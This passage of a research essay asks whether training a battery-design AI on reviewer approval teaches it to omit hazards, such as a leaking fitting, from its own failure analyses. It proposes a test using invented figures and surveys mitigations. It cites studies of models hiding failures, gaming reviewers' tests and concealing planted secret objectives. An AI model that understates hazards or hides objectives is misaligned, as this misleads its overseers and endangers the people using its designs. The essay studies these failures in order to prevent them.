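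This is decent evidence that specific instructions change how a model writes. The test varied only the instructions, so it isn't evidence about the slots. It also didn't measure accuracy, so a reply could avoid every listed fault and still miss the leak. The team wrote both the principles and the scoring rules, and practicing safety engineers haven't independently scored the replies.

The study's negative result came from a different measure. Tetteh and colleagues used keyword patterns to count how many of their principles appeared in the finished analyses. Eight of these principles were about running such a tool safely, for example by logging every call to the model. An early run suggested that only the strongest instructions produced all eight, but this did not replicate. With the random seed fixed and the sampling temperature at zero, analyses written without any principles matched six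 of the eight, compared with three for those written with the full set.

The length of the input also affected the count. Padding the description of the same system to 490 words, without adding components, produced matches for all eight. Counting hazard-related words in a failure analysis would be just as poor a measure of how much the analysis covers.

Over three repeats, the full instructions had one effect larger than the noise, reducing the two models' combined average from 143 entries with no instructions to 97. Tetteh and colleagues suggest that the instructions focused the analysis. But they didn't check whether the missing third included real dangers, and the number of entries alone can't distinguish a focused analysis from an understated one.

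### A test that separates ignorance from training

People who build a tool can have trouble explaining its errors. *Why was FLAGPT making errors and should we blame the underlying mode?* (Clegg, 2024) describes an assistant for analyzing failures that ran on GPT-4, which did not follow the assistant's built-in instructions. Telling it to follow them helped, but Clegg had no way to find the source of the remaining mistakes.

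To find out whether training on acceptance has removed the leak row, a team needs comparisons in which as little as possible changes at once. A suitable test would have four steps:

1. Collect battery packs drawn by the design system and by an unrelated system, with the same planted hazards in both sets.
2. Save the design system as it is, then train two copies for the same number of rounds. One copy earns reward when reviewers accept its designs. The control copy earns reward for simulated performance, which doesn't depend on the failure analysis.
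3. Have the saved version and both copies write a failure analysis of every pack.
4. In a fresh session, ask each version directly what would happen if the fitting leaked.

The hazards planted in a system's own designs need to match those planted in another system's designs. A system that understands leaks will rarely put a fitting above the electronics, and one that does probably doesn't understand the danger. The natural flaws in its own designs are therefore the ones it is most likely to miss. If a study compared those with another system's flaws, hazards the system failed to recognize would look like hazards it understated to protect itself.

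Planting a flaw in the system's own drawing is awkward because the drawing would then be partly an engineer's work. The team could instead write a brief that leaves room for the fitting only above the electronics, and give the same brief to the unrelated system.

The control copy is there because any further training can change what a model reports, as it did with Zhan and colleagues' code models.

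The table shows some possible outcomes, with invented figures. The first two columns of percentages give the share of packs for which the system lists the leak. The third gives the share for which it answers the direct question correctly. In every case, the control copy stays at its level before training.

| Outcome | Own packs | Other packs | Direct question | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
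| Before training | 60% | 60% | 85% | |
| After, case A | 60% | 60% | 85% | Training did not affect reporting |
| After, case B | 35% | 35% | 85% | Training taught a general habit of leaving out leaks |
| After, case C | 35% | 60% | 85% | Training taught the system to leave out leaks in its own designs |
| After, case D | 35% | 35% | 50% | Training damaged the knowledge, or the system now hides it from direct questions too |

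Before training, the system doesn't know about the leak in 15% of packs, and in another 25% it knows but doesn't mention it (assuming it answers the direct question correctly whenever it lists the leak). In case B, it fails to mention a known leak in 50% of packs, and training accounts for the 25-point increase. Including the packs where the system doesn't know about the leak, the row is missing from 65 of every 100 analyses, and 40 of those would have lacked it without the training. A reader can't tell from an individual analysis whether training caused the omission.

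Case B also shows why comparing the system's own packs with the other packs isn't enough. A habit the system learned on its own designs may carry over to other designs, and the two columns would then match despite a large effect. Case D would require examining the model's internals, for instance with a probe like Bottman and Oblomkov's.

With 200 packs of each kind, the fall from 60% to 35% would have a margin of error of about 10 points. The difference between the system's own packs and other packs in case C would be 25 points, with a margin of error of 13. The team should also include some real flaws that experts found later, in case the system recognizes planted flaws as a test.

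Existing studies have only partly tested whether an AI understates hazards in its own designs. Tetteh and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 analyze their own tool, which has a language model as a component, and someone else's code-review assistant. It produced 156 entries for the first and 140 for the second, and both analyses matched all eight principles about running such tools safely. These results show no sign that Opus was lenient towards the tool it was running in. But Opus had designed neither tool, nobody had planted hazards in them, and the experiment involved no training. Smyth and colleagues planted defects, and Bottman and Oblomkov compared models before and after training, but the models in both studies were judging things they had not made.

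A company that already trains a design system on reviewers' verdicts could run most of the test on saved versions of that system. It would need to train only the control copy.

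## Training arrangements that reduce or reverse the pressure

If that test showed that training on acceptance removes the leak row, the developers would have to change what they reward, what they train on, or which model writes the analysis. Nobody appears to have tried any of the arrangements below on a design system, so the evidence comes from arithmetic puzzles, logic, code and staged office tasks.

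### Leaving the analysis out of the reward

The simplest change is to reward only simulated performance, so that nobody's opinion of the failure analysis affects the reward. The system then loses nothing by listing the leak. But it also gains nothing by filling in a row carefully, so it will keep doing so only if its earlier habits persist.

In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model's habit of admitting failure survives training that rewards only correct answers. In their main task, a model must combine four numbers into an expression that reaches a target. They started each of 20 runs from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, which admitted 68% of its failures, and trained it for 300 steps. The trained models solved between 34% and 49% of the problems, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Ten runs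 ended above the initial 68% and ten below.

So this reward made candor a matter of chance rather than pushing steadily towards concealment. When the team kept the seed and the data fixed and changed only how the computer split up its calculations, which alters rounding errors, admissions ranged from 19% to 85%. A company that trained its battery system once could therefore get a candid one or a silent one without doing anything differently.

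Admitting that an answer is wrong is simpler than listing the hazards of a design that may be sound, and the spread was smaller in tests with Gemma and Phi models. Still, the result is a reason not to judge this arrangement by a single training run.

The reward can also affect the report by accident. The rewards and penalties that an analysis receives through a simulator's score should mostly cancel out, but an admission of failure appears only in replies that failed, so it is penalized with them. Feng and colleagues found that the training signal discouraged the admission in all 517 groups of replies where this could matter. The leak row could be penalized in the same way if packs with badly placed fittings also tend to cool poorly. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, excluding the report's words from that signal raised admissions by 19 percentage points on average, but larger follow-ups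 did not show that it made the runs more alike.

Anchoring, a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, reduced the standard deviation of the admission rate between runs from 19 percentage points to 9 when applied only to failed replies in the correct format. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation fell from 28 points to 9, and false claims of success fell from 27% of failures to 14%. The smaller of the two models solved somewhat fewer problems as a result. Anchoring also preserves the starting model's behavior, so a system that never listed leaks would continue to omit them.

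### Scoring the analysis separately

To give the system a reason for care, developers can score the analysis on its own:

$$R = R_{\text{design}}(\text{drawing}) + \lambda\, R_{\text{report}}(\text{analysis},\, \text{drawing})$$

The weight λ sets how much the report's score counts toward the reward. If testers score the design without reading the analysis, reporting a real leak raises the report's score without changing the design's score.

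In the closest precedent, Joglekar and colleagues (2025) trained models to follow an answer with a "confession" and rewarded the confession for honesty, independently of the answer. Feng and colleagues cite this work as evidence that directly rewarding reporting can be effective.

Having the model list hazards in a separate form may achieve little if the form isn't rewarded separately. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) studied a model that was prompted, but not trained, to write a self-report alongside its answer. The self-report mirrored the answer's prose. A "known hazards" field could likewise omit the same hazards as the rest of the analysis.

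Even with two separate scores, the pressure to hide hazards can return through the choice of training examples. Companies use failure analyses to decide which designs to accept, and accepted designs are attractive training examples. In the earlier example, the reviewer accepts 80% of packs whose analysis hides the leak and 65% of those whose analysis reports it. If half of the replies report the leak, only 45% of the accepted ones do. If the company repeatedly trains the next version to imitate the accepted replies, the odds of a candid report are multiplied by 0.65/0.80 each round. The share of replies that report the leak then falls to 26% after five rounds and 11% after ten, even though the reward contains no penalty for candor. The company could prevent this by keeping reviewers' verdicts out of the training data, but it would lose the information they provide about good design.

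The design's own score can also discourage the system from listing hazards. A battery pack that can catch fire should score badly, so suppose testers subtract 1 point when they find a leak that could start a fire. If they always find the leak when the analysis lists it, but only 30% of the time when it doesn't, listing it lowers the design's score by 0.7 points on average. The system then benefits from listing the leak only if the report's score rises by more than 0.7 points for doing so. This penalty disappears only if testers search every pack equally hard, whatever its analysis lists.

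### Paying for confirmed hazards

The obvious way to score the report is to reward hazards that a test confirms. The expected reward for a reported hazard must exceed the reward for a clean report, but not by too much. In the code experiments, a ratio of 2 gave good results and a ratio of 3 did not. If a clean report on the battery pack earns a reward of 0.80 and tests confirm 60% of reported hazards, a ratio of 2 requires a reward of 2.67 per confirmed hazard. A reward of 2.93 would reach the predicted ceiling ratio of about 2.2, which leaves little room for error even if the figures for code carried over.

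Bottman and Oblomkov tested a schedule they call "generous, then cut". The developer first gives a large reward for checked findings, so that the model gets better at producing them. Once the model succeeds more often, the developer lowers the reward to a level that would have been too low at the start.

In one experiment on the logic task with two-level proofs, a model trained for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, which was then cut to 0.95, as calculated from the original success rate of 0.77. The success rate had risen to 0.87 by then, so the true ratio after the cut was 1.06. The model stayed between 89% and 99% honest for the next 100 steps, without the deep dip in honesty seen in runs that trained at 0.95 from the start.

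The harder task with three-level proofs is the better test, because models trained without an initial higher-reward phase did not recover on it. That phase lasted 200 steps and rewarded only answers with a valid proof or refutation, which raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. After the reward was reduced, all three runs stayed at least 67% honest and ended between 78% and 82%. The three runs that started at the lower reward ended between 20% and 47%.

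Checking matters as well as the size of the reward. When Bottman and Oblomkov ran the first phase on the easier task with random rewards of the same average size, the success rate did not rise, and honesty fell to 29% after they cut the reward, then recovered to 83%. The evidence is thin because each task had only one model from the high-reward phase, and the team did not try the schedule on code, where large rewards caused false alarms. A less abrupt option would be to keep adjusting the reward as the success rate changes. Bottman and Oblomkov cite concurrent work by Arora and colleagues that does this for the reward on a safe fallback answer.

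The reward for reporting hazards also has to start before the reporting disappears. In code experiments, Feng and colleagues found that a direct reward could restore reporting while some of the model's replies still contained it, but not once none did. If the battery system no longer produces a leak row in any of its attempts, the developers would have to restore the row, through worked examples or a template with a slot for every fitting, before they could reward it.

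Rewarding candid reports can also encourage a design system to introduce flaws, which the code models could not do because they had no control over whether a program contained a bug. With the figures above, a candid report on a flawed pack receives an average reward of 0.6 × 2.67 = 1.60, while a clean report on a sound pack receives 0.80. Training would therefore favor packs with hazards that are easy to confirm, unless each such flaw lowered the design's own score by more than 0.80.

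A cleaner solution would be to hold the design fixed, sample several analyses of it, and compare them only with each other. Every analysis then has the same hazards to report, and the reward gives no credit to the design choices that created them.

### Training a separate analyst

Developers can have a different model write the failure analysis. That model is never rewarded when a design is accepted. Developers can train it on design packs in which they have planted hazards, so they know what the analysis should find.

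*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes an early example from code review. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into model-written programs and explained each bug as if they had caught it in review. They could run a version of the critic and were asked to make sure that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The team did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find. The team then trained the critic with reinforcement learning, using a reward that predicted how people would rank its critiques.

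Each of these steps has a counterpart for batteries, and so does each weakness. Most of the training data contained a planted bug, although the team added some unmodified answers. An analyst that almost always sees flawed packs may learn that every pack is flawed. Planted bugs also differ from naturally occurring ones, and an engineer can only plant kinds of leaks that engineers already know about. The reward was still a prediction of human opinion, so a plausible hazard that isn't real could score well unless someone checks it.

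The analyst's independence depends on its reward. If both models earn a point when the pack passes review, the analyst has the same reason to omit the leak as the designer had. If the analyst instead earns a point for each confirmed hazard and the designer loses one, the analyst gains by being thorough. The designer gains by removing hazards, but also by putting them where the analyst doesn't look. Wen and colleagues saw something similar when their model learned to write incorrect programs that passed the tests reviewers usually wrote. The analyst therefore needs retraining on the designer's latest packs.

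Using one model to generate designs and analyze their failures is cheaper, but it introduces a bias that can arise even when training doesn't reward understating hazards. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code and actions for correctness or risk. The models tended to rate the same work as safer and more correct when it appeared in the conversation where they had apparently produced it than when it was presented in a new conversation as something a user had supplied.

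When GPT-5 rated its own code in a new conversation, it rated a working patch above a broken one in 99% of comparisons. That fell to 92% when it was asked for the rating in the next turn, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply. It inflated its ratings of broken patches more than those of working ones. In another setting, comments planted in the code led the model to write insecure patches, and the model was five times as likely to approve them when it judged them as its own earlier work.

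The worst of these arrangements is to have a system return a drawing and its failure analysis in a single reply. In tests on code, extra reasoning did not consistently help, but moving the question to a new conversation did. Telling the model there that it had written the code made little difference, so the bias seems to come from continuing its own work rather than from being identified as the author. A fresh session is therefore a cheap improvement, even for a company that can't afford a second model.

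Even in a fresh session, a model that hasn't learned how seals age will miss the leak, and a habit it learned as a designer may carry over through the shared weights. Khullar and colleagues also found that the bias was often weak or absent when a model rated another model's work. A developer who tests the analyst only on a standard set of packs designed by others could therefore overestimate how well it will analyze its own packs.

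### Waiting for test and field results

When a seal leaks in its eighth year, developers learn what the reviewer could only guess at. They could reward the system based on what happens to its packs, but the effect would depend heavily on the details of the penalty.

Suppose that 5% of the packs with this hazard leak in service, and that the reviewer never finds a leak that the analysis omits. If every leak reduces the system's reward by L, the expected reward is 0.80(1 − 0.05L) for hiding the hazard and 0.65(1 − 0.05L) for reporting it. Hiding has the higher expected reward when L is below 20. Above 20, reporting does, but only because packs with a reported hazard are rejected more often, and rejected packs can't leak. If only unlisted leaks are penalized, the expected reward for reporting is 0.65 regardless of L, which exceeds the reward for hiding once L passes 3.75. The system could then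 avoid the penalty by listing every conceivable leak, so this arrangement also needs a penalty for listing hazards that turn out not to be real.

By the eighth year, the company will have replaced the AI system many times. The pack may also have leaked because a worker under-tightened the fitting. Aging tests at high temperature shorten the wait, but only for hazards that someone has thought to test for.

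In ordinary training on human feedback, people rate a result by the consequences they expect, and the AI's own output can distort those expectations. *RLHS* (2025) proposes showing people a simulated outcome before they rate the result, which avoids the wait for a real one. The paper's theory predicts that the resulting rewards will generally fit people's real interests better. For example, a reviewer would see how a battery pack performs over eight simulated years of service before rating it. This helps only if the simulation includes the aging of seals and doesn't rely on unverified claims from the failure analysis.

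Other people's work also gets in the way of attribution. Engineers usually correct the analysis before anyone builds the pack, so a safe pack may reflect their care and not the system's. Ye (2026), in *Washed Out by the Crowd?*, models this problem for any first report that others later revise. An analyst's careful work raises the chance that the first report is right by Δ. Reviewers then preserve a correct report with probability S and repair a mistaken one with probability R. An organization can reward the analyst when the final report proves right, or when the final report agrees with the first. Careful work raises the chance of each reward by

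$$\text{final report right:}\;\; \Delta\,(S-R), \qquad \text{first and last agree:}\;\; \Delta\,(S+R-1)$$

The higher of the two gives the stronger incentive. When both are positive, agreement is better if reviewers fix at least half of the mistakes.

For the leak row, suppose a careful analysis is right 90% of the time and a careless one 70%, so Δ is 20 points. With strong reviewers, who keep 95% of correct analyses (S = 0.95) and fix 80% of wrong ones (R = 0.80), the final report is right 93.5% of the time after a careful analysis and 90.5% after a careless one. The system would learn only from that 3-point gap. Agreement between the analysis and the final report gives a gap of 15 points, because strong reviewers overturn most careless mistakes.

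The ranking reverses when reviewers catch few of the AI's omissions. In Siddique's model, an engineer who reads the AI's list first finds 8.6% of the hazards the AI missed and wrongly removes none, so S = 1 and R = 0.086. The gap is then 18 points for a correct final report and under 2 points for agreement, because reviewers change almost nothing.

In Ye's model, analysts can be lazy but can't choose how to word their reports, because the report is fixed once the investigation ends. A trained system that can choose its wording, and is rewarded whenever reviewers leave its report unchanged, would gain from writing rows that nobody questions. This would recreate the incentive to understate hazards. Rewarding agreement is therefore risky for failure analyses, even with strong reviewers.

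In the model, a better approach is for the organization to keep the first report and compare it with the truth once that is known. The gap is then the full 20 points, however good the reviewers are. A company should therefore archive the system's original analysis before any engineer edits it, and score that version when test or field results arrive.

### Fine-tuning on honest admissions

Developers can also leave the reward unchanged and teach the system to answer honestly when asked what it left out. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, tried a simple form of this on GPT-4.1. They wrote 385 school-level questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, and made two short conversations from each question, one where the model answers correctly and one where it answers wrongly. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model tells the truth. They trained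 the model on its first answers as well as its honest follow-ups, so it also learned to make some mistakes on purpose.

The team then gave the model four much longer tasks, of 20 to 150 turns, each with a secret objective it was told never to reveal. In one, the model had to book flights for a group of visitors but secretly use only American Airlines, even though its flights cost far more. Afterwards the team asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

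The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a secret. The fine-tuned model nearly always confessed when it had one, and it falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases where there was none. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.98 out of 1. Follow-up questions drew out between 28% and 100% of the details from the fine-tuned model, depending on the task, and none from the original. On three of the four tasks, this held even when the model had a harmless cover story to offer instead.

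Training a model to admit wrong answers about school science also led it to admit a secret in a long office task. In a further experiment, the model trained only on the admissions, with the wrong answers supplied for it, and revealed no details on any task. In another, training it to admit errors on questions it confidently got wrong had little effect, because it didn't believe it had made any. Training it to report what it believed restored much of the effect. A battery version should therefore use hazards that the system already recognizes, because making it confess to leaks it could not have foreseen would teach it to recite admissions rather than report what it believes.

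The method does not stop the behavior. The fine-tuned model pursued its secret objectives as successfully as before, so a design system might still leave out the leak and mention it only when an engineer asked. Questions about harm worked less well than questions about hidden objectives. Li and colleagues suspect that earlier training makes models less likely to call their own work harmful, which would be a handicap in a hazard review. When a user's instructions conflicted with the developer's, the fine-tuned model followed the developer's in 61% of cases, down from 72% before fine-tuning.

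To avoid such side effects, the team also left the working model unchanged and questioned a fine-tuned copy about the record of the original's work. The copy still did far better than the original, though the cover stories now fooled it.

The researchers name three limits, all relevant here. The incentive to conceal was only an instruction in the prompt, which may be weak. The model could also read its objective in the prompt, and an objective built in by training might behave differently. Lastly, the model has to be able to state its objective. A system that leaves leaks out of its failure analyses from habit may have no objective to report, although it could still answer a direct question about the fitting.

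Later training could also reduce the model's honesty. Feng and colleagues' models had learned to admit failures before reinforcement learning, but in some runs they lost most of that tendency. It would be safer to fine-tune for honesty after the last round of training on acceptance, or to test after every round whether the model still admits failures.

### Keeping the system ignorant of people

The last arrangement would train the system only on drawings, material data and simulations, so it would not learn what reassures a reviewer. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue for building advanced AI this way, and their main example is a design problem.

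When an AI designs a transit system for a new city and supports its plans with sensible arguments, how far officials should trust the plans depends partly on what the AI knows about people. If it knows a lot about transit and nothing about people, a plan that looks good is probably good, because the AI had no other way to make it look good. If it also has an accurate model of what people approve of, the plan may look good because the AI designed it to win approval, and the officials' judgment is no longer an independent check. Similarly, an exam score is weaker evidence of knowledge when a student has studied past papers instead of the subject.

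The argument also applies if a bug gives the AI the wrong goal, since an AI that understands people can more easily hide the error or exploit their mistakes.

This is a good reason to expect no deliberate deception, since a battery system without any notion of a reviewer can't plan to mislead one or act on a belief about what the grader rewards. But training on acceptance can still select for analyses that omit the leak row, whatever the system knows about people. The verdicts would also gradually put information about reviewers into its weights. Kumar and Garrabrant count a learned model of human yes-or-no approval as a model of people, so training on acceptance would break their rule.

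Selection remains even when training uses no human judgment. People examine the results, reject the versions of the AI they dislike and try again, which favors versions that fool the examination. This selection is probably weaker than selection inside training because it happens much less often.

Choosing between trained systems by their acceptance rates could still favor concealment, because candor varies so much between training runs. Suppose a company trains two battery systems on simulated performance alone, and by chance one reports the leak 90% of the time and the other 26%. At the acceptance rates used earlier, reviewers would pass 66.5% of the first system's packs and 76.1% of the second's. A manager who kept the system with the higher acceptance rate would keep the one that reports leaks less often.

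The arrangement is also hard to carry out. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even technical tasks carry traces of the people who set them, and that good performance may require models of people. Failure analysis needs such models, because a system that knew nothing about people would miss hazards such as a worker under-tightening a fitting, a family sleeping above a charging car, or a technician turning a key that shuts off the alarms. It might be more practical to train the design system on technical data and give the analysis to a separate model that understands how people use batteries.

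### The arrangements side by side

The table sets out the effect that each arrangement should have on the battery system.

| Arrangement | Effect on the pressure to understate | Closest evidence | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the analysis out of the reward | Removes most of it, but gives no reason for care | Twenty runs on arithmetic puzzles, with 26% to 90% of failures admitted | Candor drifts by chance; anchoring limits the drift |
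| Score the analysis separately | Removes it, and reverses it if accuracy pays enough | Work on "confessions", known here through later papers | Developers select accepted designs for further training |
| Pay for confirmed hazards | Reverses it within a range of payments | Runs on logic and code, including "generous, then cut" on logic | False alarms, easy hazards, and flaws that exist to be found |
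| Train a separate analyst | Gives the job to a model with no stake in acceptance | A code critic that trained on planted bugs; ratings of models' own work | Joint rewards, shared weights, and unfamiliar hazards |
| Reward later results | Reverses it if only unlisted failures cost reward | Economic theory | Long delays, and credit for other people's repairs |
| Fine-tune on honest admissions | Leaves it in place, but makes direct questions more useful | Four staged tasks with secret objectives | Weak or untested against omissions that training has built in |
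| Keep the system ignorant of people | Prevents planned deception, but not selection for reassuring reports | Argument only | Verdicts teach it about reviewers, and it misses human error |
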